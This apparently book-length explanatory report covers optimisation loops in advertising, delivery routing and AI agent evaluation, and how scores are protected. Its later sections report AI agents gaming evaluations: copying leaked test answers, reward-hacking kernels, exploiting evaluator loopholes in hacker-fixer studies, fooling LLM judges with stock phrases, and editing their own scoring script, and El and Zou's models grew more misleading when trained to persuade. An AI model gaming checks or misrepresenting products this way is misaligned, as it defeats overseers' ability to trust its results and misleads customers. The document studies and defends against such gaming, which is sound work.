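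The ten-week test in 2024 included 34,849 American advertisers. A random half had a writing tool that used the new model, AdLlama, and the others had the same tool with a model that imitated good ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from under 1% to about 13%, so it is fairly well established that AdLlama raised click rates, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

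The model had been trained to increase predicted clicks, and real clicks went up, which doesn't happen with many proxies. Better text may not explain the whole increase, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but their main results cover clicks, not purchases, and eBay's brand ads got many clicks with little effect on sales.

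AdLlama learned from a fixed set of old ads, not from the results of its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those results back into training. Each round would then need real people to see the ads, so the supply of customers would again limit the agent.

One way round the shortage is to simulate customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated shoppers chose between them. The shoppers were all instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most shoppers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' thoughts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

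El and Zou then tested the trained models on new products. They measured each model's success by how far its win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. They also had another language model check each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Win rate above 50% | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
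| Llama, with text feedback | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misleading pitches. In the other version, the rate rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The "sales" are choices between two pitches, not actual purchases.

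However, misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although nobody had asked for it. It rose most with Qwen, which gained almost nothing in return, so these results don't show that selling more requires dishonesty. They fit a simpler explanation, that the score didn't reward accuracy. Both models were small, and a more capable one might be better at following the instruction to be truthful or at finding claims that sell.

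The improvement in persuasion also held with real people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with simulated shoppers.

People who compare two descriptions can't tell which one is false, and neither could the simulated shoppers, who saw only the pitches. A real customer finds out when the product arrives, and may then return it or stop buying from the shop. An agent scored on the first reaction gets no signal from returns or lost customers, so a company using such a loop would need to check every claim in a pitch against the product's specifications before publishing it.

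## What makes one delivery route or schedule better than another?

A delivery company knows by evening how far its vans drove and which parcels were late, whereas an advertiser may wait months to learn whether an ad paid off. Logistics has also had exact objectives for decades. Planners try to reduce distance, driving time, the number of vehicles or lateness, and researchers have written very good solvers, which are programs that search for plans with low totals.

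The best-known routing problem, the travelling salesman problem, is to find the shortest tour through a set of stops. A delivery round is small enough to solve, despite the problem's reputation for being impossible. In Just Passing Through's *JPT Optimization*, three academics who won an Amazon routing competition report that their solver, given one second per route on a laptop, found the shortest possible tour for 1,058 of 1,107 real delivery routes with about 140 stops each.

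An agent asked to shorten these tours could barely improve them. Yet the tours that Amazon's drivers followed took 13% longer on average. Either the drivers were wasting a lot of time, or the shortest tour isn't the best one. The hard part in logistics is often working out which, because a solver minimises only the objective someone has specified.

### The price of a late parcel

Suppose a company prices a day's plan as

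cost = $1 × minutes driven + $80 × vans used + λ × total minutes late,

where λ is the price it puts on a minute of lateness. A dollar per minute of driving is realistic. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, estimate that one unproductive minute per driver per day would cost the parcel company UPS $15 million a year. With 55,000 drivers, that is about a dollar a minute.

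| | Minutes driven | Vans | Minutes late | Cost if λ = $1 | Cost if λ = $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 600 | 2 | 90 | $850 | $940 |
| Plan B | 640 | 3 | 10 | $890 | $900 |

Plan A is cheaper than Plan B if a minute of lateness costs less than $1.50, and Plan B is cheaper if it costs more. A solver can find the cheapest plan once that cost is set, but it can't determine how much the company's customers mind waiting.

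The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose Plan A delivers three parcels 30 minutes late, while Plan B delivers ten parcels one minute late. If the company charges a flat $20 for each late parcel instead of a price per minute, Plan A costs $820 and Plan B costs $1,080, although Plan B's customers would hardly notice the delay. A flat charge also doesn't increase once a parcel has missed its deadline, so the solver may leave that parcel until the end of the day.

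### A competition to imitate drivers

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a routing competition without writing such a formula. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) explain in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* that most routing research minimises an explicit quantity, such as total time. Competitors instead had to propose routes that an experienced driver would consider good.

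The competitors received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, including the order of each driver's stops. Amazon had labelled every route as high, medium or low quality, based on productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience. The competitors' programs then had to order the stops on about 3,000 hidden routes, all of high quality.

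The score measured how far each proposed order was from the driver's:

score = sequence deviation × (weighted edit distance / number of edits).

*Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Winkenbach and Merchán, 2021) describes two measures of how far a route differs from the driver's. Sequence deviation runs from 0 to 1 and compares only the order of the stops. The edit distance adds up the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one route into the other, weighting each by the physical distance between the stops involved. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore raises the edit distance only a little, while visiting a distant district at the wrong time raises it a lot. A perfect copy of the driver's route scores 0.

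*Just Passing Through* compared several kinds of tour on the 1,107 routes. A zone is a small planning area that Amazon assigns to each parcel and prints on its label.

| Tour | Average travel time | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 180.9 minutes | 0.0703 |
| Shortest that finishes each zone before starting another | 187.3 minutes | 0.0487 |
| Same, but with the zones in the driver's order | 195.4 minutes | 0.0051 |
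| The driver's own | 204.2 minutes | 0 |

The shortest tours had the worst score, and every step towards the drivers' routes added driving time. The zones explain much of this. Just Passing Through inferred from photographs that drivers had posted online that parcels for the same zone travel in the same bag. A driver who finishes one zone before starting the next always knows where to look for the next parcel and can fold each bag away once it is empty. The shortest tour switches between zones whenever that saves a few seconds of driving.

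It saves about 23 minutes of driving per route. That saving would disappear if switching between bags added ten seconds at each of 140 stops. The travel times in the data cover only the journeys between stops, so a solver that minimises them leaves out the time drivers spend searching inside the van.

All three prizewinning teams used methods that the winners describe as traditional, although the organisers had hoped that machine learning would outperform traditional optimisation. The winning program was an ordinary solver with added penalties, based on patterns in the 6,112 routes, for leaving a zone unfinished or visiting zones in an unusual order. These penalties lowered its score to 0.0199 on the public routes. After some final changes, it scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, a mild version of the overfitting that agents showed on ALE-Bench. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon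 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that a neural network trained only to find short tours scored 0.11. The paper's own method, which learned the usual order of zones from the drivers and used a solver for the order within each zone, scored 0.0374. The large gains came from changing the solver's objective, because it could already find short tours.

Another approach works backwards from the drivers' choices to an objective that would explain them. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) applies this to the Amazon data. It gives each move from zone i to zone j the cost

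cost(i, j) = distance(i, j) − rewards for staying within the same group of zones,

and looks for rewards that make the drivers' routes as close as possible to the cheapest. Two such rewards lowered the score from 0.063 to 0.057, and adjusting the costs between individual zones brought it down to 0.053. Adjusting those costs without any rewards got no further than 0.057, and the resulting routes still crossed between the larger groups of zones at least 24% more often than the drivers did. The winners of the competition scored much better, but this method produces a short formula that planners can read and argue with.

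### Is the driver's route better?

Winkenbach and Merchán give examples of things experienced drivers know that a route's distance doesn't capture: how traffic changes during the day, where parking is safe and convenient, and when customers are likely to be home. Copying drivers is a way to use this knowledge without writing it down.

But a score for imitation counts every departure from the driver's route as an error, even one that improves it. In the table above, the tours that keep the driver's order of zones and rearrange only the stops within them are almost nine minutes shorter than the drivers' own. If that saving is real, the company and the driver would both prefer the shorter tour. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) makes the related criticism that the competition left out the total cost of a route, one of the industry's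 main objectives. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) points out that drivers who change a route to suit themselves may use more fuel or time, or lose the benefit of how the van was packed.

Amazon's software also partly shaped the drivers' routes. Cook, Held and Helsgaun note in *Just Passing Through* that Amazon gives its drivers a computed route, which they then adjust. The competitors never saw the computed routes, so they couldn't separate the drivers' knowledge from the software's influence. Amazon's quality labels help a little because they connect the examples to results the company cares about. However, each label covers a whole day's route, and a good route can include some poor choices.

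Drivers elsewhere also depart from their plans. In *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, Li and Phillips (2018) studied the delivery crews of a large soft drink company and found that 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order (cited in Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025, *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*).

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul examined 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict travel times, calculated the quickest route for each courier, and compared it with the route the courier took. The median courier's route was 54% longer in predicted time than the quickest one. Couriers tended to pick the nearest next stop even when going to a farther one would have shortened the whole route, and they did so more at rush hour and when they had many packages left.

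This suggests that drivers' choices partly reflect a mental shortcut, which a program trained to imitate them would learn along with their local knowledge. But the 54% probably overstates the waste, because the calculated route was simplified, didn't account for whether a customer was in, and may never have been seen by the couriers. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also found that the median journey took 51% longer than predicted, and they conclude that couriers don't know more about traffic than the model. The longer times could also mean that the model missed things that slow couriers down, such as parking or lifts, in which case its "quickest" routes may not have been the quickest.

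### How UPS found out what a good route was

UPS had to answer the same question when it built ORION, the software that plans its American drivers' routes. Its engineers began with the textbook objective of finding the cheapest route that met every promised delivery time. Laboratory tests predicted savings, but a team followed the routes in a car and concluded after several months that drivers couldn't use them. UPS stopped the tests and gave the project 12 months to prove itself.

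Holland and colleagues, who worked on the system, report that its routes followed no regular pattern from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers would have spent longer looking for packages. The software also left some business deliveries until the end of the day, although businesses expected them early, and the maps put some customers in the wrong place.

UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few rules that defined a good route. The engineers took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, built several versions of it by hand for each day, and studied what made some of them workable. They then gave each customer an earliest and latest position in the sequence, based on past deliveries, and made left turns and zigzagging across busy streets count more heavily against a route. The software could place a customer outside the position limits, but it incurred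 a penalty for doing so.

In October 2007, a UPS vice president rode along on one of the new routes and asked halfway through whether the company had spent years "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it". Holland and colleagues agree that some of UPS's long-standing performance metrics had worked against the project's aims.

With the corrected objective, ORION adjusted the regular routes better, on average, than the drivers did. A score based on how closely it imitated the drivers could not have shown this. UPS reported that ORION cost more than $295 million and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 drivers were using it.

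Much of the work went into making the formal problem match the real one. Preparing each route, which included correcting the maps and data and training people, took an average of six days, or about 330,000 days of work for 55,000 routes. UPS also needed a better search method, because it had to produce each route in the short time between loading the last package and the driver's departure. Holland and colleagues found no published algorithm that was fast enough, so they developed their own.

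### Scoring a schedule by replaying the past

A company can't try thousands of candidate plans on its own vans and customers, so an optimisation loop in logistics usually needs a simulator. The best-documented success is AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The problem resembles loading parcels into vans, except that each job uses both processor time and memory rather than space.

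AlphaEvolve started from the formula that Google was already using. The one it found is short enough to check by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest priority. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate.

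Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| | Free before the job | c | m | Priority | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine X | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| Machine Y | 16 processors, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | −4.56 | 12 processors, 4 GB |

Under the formula, the job goes to X, which then has room for another job of the same kind. On Y, the job would leave 12 processors free but very little memory, so many of those processors would go unused.

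In the search described earlier, Novikov and colleagues scored each formula by replaying past workloads in a simulator. They confirmed the winning formula's average gain of 0.7% on unseen workloads and in measurements after the rollout. When they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the formula had been in production for more than a year. They had preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

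Replaying past workloads works well for testing Google's job scheduling because the records contain almost everything that matters. They show what resources each job requested and what each machine had free, and a job runs on whichever machine it is assigned. A delivery simulator has to predict traffic, parking, customers who are out and drivers who ignore the plan. If it assumes that drivers follow every route exactly, it will give high scores to routes like UPS's first ones.

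The 0.7% depends on an estimate of what would have happened under the old formula, because Google introduced the new one across its whole fleet. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they made that estimate. Still, the new formula had already beaten the old one on unseen workloads, and 0.7% of a fleet that size is a lot of computing.

### What logistics companies report

FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve in a Polish warehouse with more than 17,700 storage locations, where workers on electric trucks collect cartons. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026) describe the score in unusual detail in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*. It was the average distance travelled per item picked on a sample of 60 tours, plus penalties for overloading a truck, missing an order, assigning the same box twice, making older orders wait behind newer ones, or taking too long to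 compute.

The company reports that the new rules, now in use, are 10.4% more efficient than its previous best method and will save more than 15,000 kilometres a year at full scale. The previous method chose routes one step at a time, which left room for a better search, and this case counts against the idea that logistics has no improvements left to find. But the 60 tours cover little more than an hour of work, and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, who work for FM Logistic and Google, don't mention a test on other tours. The listed penalties also leave out trucks getting in one another's way, although several dozen can share the floor. Comparing picks per hour before and after the change would show whether the shorter distances saved time.

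Other users report less detail. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain planning software, says that in early tests on benchmark data, AlphaEvolve improved key measures of forecast accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by over 90%. The BASF simulation mentioned earlier covers the supply network of the company's agricultural business. According to Google Cloud, this network has 180 production sites, where planners make thousands of decisions a day about what to produce and how much stock to hold. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say that the simulation copies these decisions and improved BASF's planning and forecasting models by over 80%, but they don't define that figure.

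Copying human planners makes sense for BASF's simulator, which should predict what planners will do. It becomes a problem only if the company also treats a close match with the planners as proof that a decision is good.

### Testing a plan when everyone shares the same vans

A good result in a simulator still needs a test in real operations. Randomly splitting visitors into two groups works on the booking company's website because the page one visitor sees has almost no effect on other visitors. Two groups of deliveries do affect each other, because they compete for the same vehicles, drivers and stock.

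Suppose a restaurant delivery company averages 30 minutes per delivery and tests a new rule for assigning couriers on a random half of its orders. The rule reserves nearby couriers sooner, so orders under it take 27 minutes, while the others take 33 because they get whichever couriers are left. The test shows a six-minute gain, but the overall average is still 30. If the company applies the rule to every order, there are no other orders to take couriers from, and the gain disappears.

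Statisticians call this interference. It also happens when a chain of shops tests a new ordering rule in half its branches while one warehouse supplies them all. If the rule makes those branches order earlier, their shelves are fuller partly because they receive stock that would otherwise have gone to the other branches.

UPS guarded against this problem in 2008, when it first tested ORION at scale. It used the software for every route at a small centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers, so that some routes couldn't improve at the expense of others. The centre's overall result improved only after the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the drivers and managers.

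A company with only one city, or with cities too different to compare, can run a switchback experiment. The whole city uses the old rule for some periods and the new rule for others, in a random order. The estimated effect is

average result in periods with the new rule − average result in periods with the old rule.

At any moment every order follows the same rule, so no order gains by taking a courier from the other group.

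The main drawback is that the experiment takes a long time. Rain or a football match affects all the orders in a period together, so the sample size is now the number of periods rather than the number of orders. Suppose average delivery times vary by 4% between half-days, and the company wants to detect a 1% improvement. The sample-size formula used earlier for noisy timings gives 251 half-days under each rule, or 251 days in total. Running the experiment in ten similar cities at once would reduce this to about 25 days, and comparing Mondays with Mondays would reduce it further.

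Shorter periods would give more data per day, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. If the old rule has left all the couriers on the wrong side of town, the new rule starts at a disadvantage. The company can discard the first half hour after each switch, but the more often it switches, the larger the share of data it loses. Frequent switching would also work badly for some systems. UPS's drivers rely on routes that stay much the same from day to day, and neither planning method could provide that if the two alternated.

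No switchback experiment could keep up with an agent that proposes a hundred changes a night, so only a few of the changes that do best in the simulator can be tested on real deliveries. The results would also show where the simulator needs correcting.

### Targets that people learned to meet

Organisations have long judged transport by punctuality targets, and people have found ways to meet them without improving the service. Until 2017, ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. A paramedic arriving by car could meet the target, even if the patient then had to wait for an ambulance to take them to hospital. Inspectors also found that some services had changed recorded times from just over eight minutes to just under.

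Such a target gives even an honest dispatcher a reason to send the only free ambulance to a patient who has waited three minutes instead of one who has waited nine, because the first call can still meet the target and the second has already missed it. A flat charge for a late parcel has the same flaw. For the most urgent calls, the standard that replaced the target sets an average response time of seven minutes, so every minute counts, and also requires 90% of responses within 15 minutes.

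Airlines can raise their on-time rate by scheduling more time for each flight. The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes after its scheduled time, and the airline sets the schedule. Suppose a flight takes 120 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the airline schedules it at 120 minutes, about 84% of flights arrive on time. If it schedules 130 minutes, the figure rises to about 95%, although the flights are no faster or more reliable. Airlines do pad their schedules, and a realistic timetable can help passengers plan.

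Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe research by Arora and colleagues on parcel drivers who marked deliveries as failed without attempting them. The drivers did this when earlier attempts had failed, the customer was unlikely to complain, and delivery would probably succeed the next day.

People did all of this, and some of them knew they were cheating. An AI agent could do the same without intending to cheat. If it could change both the routes and the promised delivery times, it would try later promises and, if scored on punctuality, keep them. A delivery company can prevent this by fixing the promised times before the search begins. It would still have to penalise every minute of lateness, or the agent could raise its score by neglecting parcels that were already late.

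## Can the score be protected, or replaced by a learned judge?

The simplest way to protect a score is to keep whatever determines it out of the agent's reach. A delivery company, for example, can fix its promised times before the search begins and run the evaluator on a separate machine that receives candidates and returns only a number.

The agent must also be unable to read the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that improved the instructions for AI agents, most of which reviewed contracts. In some early runs, the agents could open files from previous tests that contained the expected answers. They copied the answers and passed all 47 cases of one test, compared with 68.1% without the files. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination, which means solving a task with information the evaluators did not intend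 the agent to have.

A mistake in the test revealed the problem. In one case, the expected answer treated a full stop in a standard opening clause as a serious breach of policy. No honest reviewer would do that, yet the agents gave the expected answer. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. A canary requires only one test case and can expose a leak that nobody had thought of, but it may miss an agent that copies only some of the answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a related method to measure cheating. It plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

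Fresh inputs protect against stored answers. The table of outputs that Codex submitted as a C compiler would have failed immediately if the evaluator had used new test programs in every round. The evaluator needs correct answers for the new inputs, so this works best when an existing program can supply them, as GCC could for the compiler. The old and new versions of the program must also run on the same fresh inputs, or an easy batch could make a useless edit look good.

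Measuring the winners again corrects for luck, but measurement may already use most of a loop's tokens. In one round that Wahi recorded in full, the language models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, propose a change and review it, while running the 100-case test used about 45 million. Measuring every candidate twice would nearly double the number of tokens used.

None of this helps if the score rewards the wrong thing, such as the speed of a kernel on its own.

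### Why a hidden check wears out

A check whose contents are hidden from the agent still leaks some information about them each time the loop uses the result to choose between candidates.

Suppose the check consists of 100 emails to the booking company, and a program has to decide whether each is a complaint. An agent that has no idea how to recognise a complaint submits random answers and learns only its total score, which is usually between 40 and 60. It keeps every set of answers that scores above 50 and reverses every set that scores below 50. Each set is now right about 54% of the time. The agent then answers each question by a majority vote of all the sets. With n questions and k submissions, the share it gets right is approximately

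Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After 100 submissions the agent scores about 79, and after 400 about 94. It would still score about 50 on new emails.

An ordinary loop that keeps whichever candidate does best on the hidden check has a similar effect, though more slowly and not by design.

Only the ratio k/n matters in the formula, so doubling the number of questions doubles the number of submissions the check can withstand. The check also lasts longer if it reveals less each time. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one. The agent may not need the extra detail. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a sign-up page and counted how many simulated users signed up. The agent averaged 110 sign-ups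 when it learned only whether the evaluator had accepted each change, and 113 when it also saw the numbers. With only three runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a larger difference.

Wahi's loops use the hidden check mainly as a warning. The part of the system that proposes changes never sees the hidden cases, and the loop raises an alarm if the visible pass rate rises while the hidden one does not. On the largest test, with 81 visible and 19 hidden cases, the visible pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points and the hidden one by 10.5. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case. Most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases, which is enough to detect a collapse but little else.

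A useful hidden check therefore needs many cases with known answers, and these can be expensive to collect. It also helps to keep a final set of cases that nobody looks at until the search is over.

### Setting one agent to attack the score

A company can also look for loopholes before its optimising agent finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common loopholes are. They told three leading models to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The tasks came from five collections that test agents on command-line work. The models had access to the task description but not the evaluator's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

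The researchers then built a loop of three agents to repair such evaluators. A "hacker" tries to pass without solving the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the evaluator to block what the hacker did. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the repair for the next round only if the solver still passes. The hacker can read the evaluator's code to find more loopholes, and fixers share repairs across tasks that use the same testing software.

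Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer, then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. KernelBench tests the ability to write fast kernels, and Terminal Bench covers a wide range of command-line tasks.

| Attempts that passed | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
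| Attacks based on published reports | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks the model devised itself | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result is impressive, particularly because a weaker model built defences that stopped a stronger one. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, another strong attacker, also fell from 61% to 0%. The figures come from a single KernelBench task, but all tasks in that set share the same evaluator code.

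However, the 98% for honest attempts required an extra repair. To save computing time, the researchers had used one fixed solution in place of the solver on KernelBench. That solution didn't submit its kernel in the standard way, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking the standard way. The final evaluator rejected every attack, but also every honest attempt. The researchers then showed the fixer the rejected honest programs. After it relaxed two defences, the evaluator accepted honest work again and still stopped the attacks.

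On Terminal Bench, the hardened evaluators also rejected some legitimate solutions. In one task, agents had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared their calculations with a reference. The test blocked fake solutions, but also legitimate ones that had changed the model's objective in a reasonable way.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts on Terminal Bench are attacks of the kind the model devised itself. Hardening would stop about 22 successful attacks and reject about 98 honest solutions that would otherwise have passed. An optimisation loop can tolerate that loss, because it can usually produce more honest candidates. But about 17 attacks would still pass, and one with a very high score is enough to make the loop choose the wrong winner. Hardening therefore helps a long search much more if it brings the success rate of attacks close to zero.

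A company with a single evaluator could not share repairs between tasks, but it might not need to. On KernelBench, a version of the method that didn't share repairs still cut the published attacks to 2% and the model's own attacks to 0%. The full run on 100 KernelBench tasks took about a day, with each task using part of a powerful GPU.

The method finds only the loopholes that its hacker can find, so a company would need to repeat it when more capable agents appear. Some tasks are also impossible to check with the available evidence. For example, if the task is to erase a file so that nobody can recover it, the evaluator may be unable to tell this from ordinary deletion, whatever the fixer does.

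### Choosing agents by a score they can't see

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system that uses hidden scores to choose the agent itself. They work at Weco AI, the company behind *SpecBench*. The system, called AIDE², has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a set of tasks and sees a public score for each attempt. The outer loop rewrites the inner agent's own program, such as how it searches and what it remembers. It judges each version a by

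g(a) = the average hidden score of the solutions that a produces.

An inner agent that fits its code to the public tests raises g only if the code also does better on the hidden tests. The outer loop should therefore favour agents whose improvements carry over to the hidden tests. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised g from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

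Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. As in *SpecBench*, they counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel became faster on its own but the complete model did not train faster. The original agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases, a version from the middle of the run and the production agent each did so in 39%, and the final version in 32%.

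That is a fall from 21 cases to 12, slightly more than chance would usually produce if the cases are independent. The final agent leads the production agent by only three cases, which could easily be luck.

It is also uncertain whether the hidden scores caused the fall. The final agent searches a wider variety of approaches, uses much shorter prompts and gives the language model a standing reminder that a hidden test will score its work. Any of these could have reduced the rate. The agent's penalty meant to prevent it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck can't have helped, because it never changed which solution the agent selected. To find out whether the hidden scores were responsible, the researchers would have to run the outer loop again with public scores and compare the resulting agents.

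One of the agent's changes fixed a scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test failed. The fix was sensible, but an agent that can fix its own scoring script could also weaken it, so the scoring was not fully separated from the agent.

The outer loop used its hidden score about a hundred times, which is enough to make the score unreliable. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, and the final version matched or beat the production agent on all of them. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each value of g requires running an agent on every task several times. If noise makes a bad rewrite score well, the outer loop builds every later version on it.

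### Language models as judges

Sometimes there is no formula to protect. Suppose the booking company wants an agent to improve its replies to guests' complaints. A formula can count the words in a reply but can't measure whether it is helpful. A language model can read the reply and give an opinion in seconds, and it can do the same for a report, a design or a contract. Wahi, who is very critical of such judges, still calls them the only option that can assess meaning at scale.

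The company could give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. The criteria for replies might include answering the guest's question and stating the correct refund. Alternatively, the judge could compare two replies and pick the better one. It then doesn't have to apply a scale consistently, but its choice doesn't show whether either reply is good enough to send. Studies that Park and Choi cite found that judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers that resemble their own. Asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, reduces the effect of position.

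Judges can be very accurate when they have the evidence they need, as was the judge that looked for rule-breaking in *INFERENCEBENCH*. Zhong and colleagues used a judge to separate cheating from honest solutions, and found no false accusations when they checked the first 49 tasks it had flagged. Park and Choi cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark in which a language model detected reward hacking in code so well that hidden tests added little. El and Zou's simulated shoppers, whose overall preferences were close to real people's, provide some support for using judges to compare options in pairs.

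Park and Choi's own experiment shows a limit to this accuracy. In each run, an agent had six rounds to improve its page, and in every round it claimed that its change would help. A stronger language model read the complete page, the change and its own earlier verdicts, then decided whether to keep the change. This judge made no errors when success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field. It did worse when success meant getting more sign-ups from simulated users, whose behaviour followed a formula that the judge couldn't see. Over three runs of that version, it kept nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight changes that increased them.

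| What decided whether to keep a change | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 77 |
| The judge | 87 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 113 |

The page began with about 33 sign-ups, so even the agent that accepted all its own changes made progress. It found the large improvements early, then lost some of the gain.

A judge this inaccurate can make a loop go backwards. It kept 62.5% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones. If good and bad changes are equally large and a share p of the proposals is good, average progress per round is proportional to

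0.625p − 0.4(1 − p).

This is negative when p is below about 39%. That threshold is very rough because Park and Choi's rates come from only 18 changes. Agents often find the easy improvements first, so p tends to fall as a search continues. In the text-rewriting experiments described earlier, p was at most 39% after the first rewrite.

The judge's reasoning was often sensible. It approved an attractive new banner that made the page heavier and so reduced sign-ups by 23, but nothing in the text showed how much the simulated users disliked heavy pages. It also rejected a change that removed email verification, because this would let in unverified users. The change raised sign-ups by seven, so the rejection counts as an error in the experiment, but a real company might agree with the judge.

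A better judge would not have solved the main problem, because the information it needed was not in the text. For the same reason, a language model can't replace the experiments that show whether an advertisement caused any sales.

### What happens when an agent optimises for a judge

A search may find features that the judge overrates, even when the text contains everything the judge needs. In one of Wahi's loops, an agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The loop changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with stock phrases the judge favoured. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent had become no better at finding faulty clauses.

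Wahi's judges were also too lenient towards code that looked professional. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory and crash. A one-off error like this matters little, but an optimisation loop could produce more and more programs with the same fault.

Wahi tried to improve the judge with a loop in which a second language model rewrote the judge's instructions and kept any change that brought its ratings of software closer to a set of reference ratings. In an early version, the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's answers after that, so it recorded each one as a 3 out of 5. The reference ratings were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the change.

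Four later attempts to improve the rubric made little difference. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its rating worked better, raising exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more of the 54 pieces of software, and another language model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54. Still, the change is worth trying because it requires almost nothing extra.

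Wahi concludes that a judge should advise and fixed rules should decide. In the resulting system, a change must pass a few mechanical checks and then satisfy the judge before the loop tries it. The loop keeps the change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. The judge can't overrule a failed check. Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had satisfied the judge and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the steps in this order also saves money, since the mechanical checks cost almost nothing, while the judge uses thousands of tokens and a full test uses millions.

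Google Cloud's alternative, described earlier, fits a fixed formula to judgements collected before the search. For the replies to guests, the formula might use the reply's length, whether it mentions the booking and whether it states the right refund. People can read the formula and remove the length term if it rewards length for no good reason.

The formula can still reproduce the judge's mistakes, and it leaves out any quality that nobody turned into a measurement. Optimising it too hard can also make the replies worse, as happened with Gao and colleagues' reward models, so the company would need to collect new judgements of the agent's best replies from time to time.

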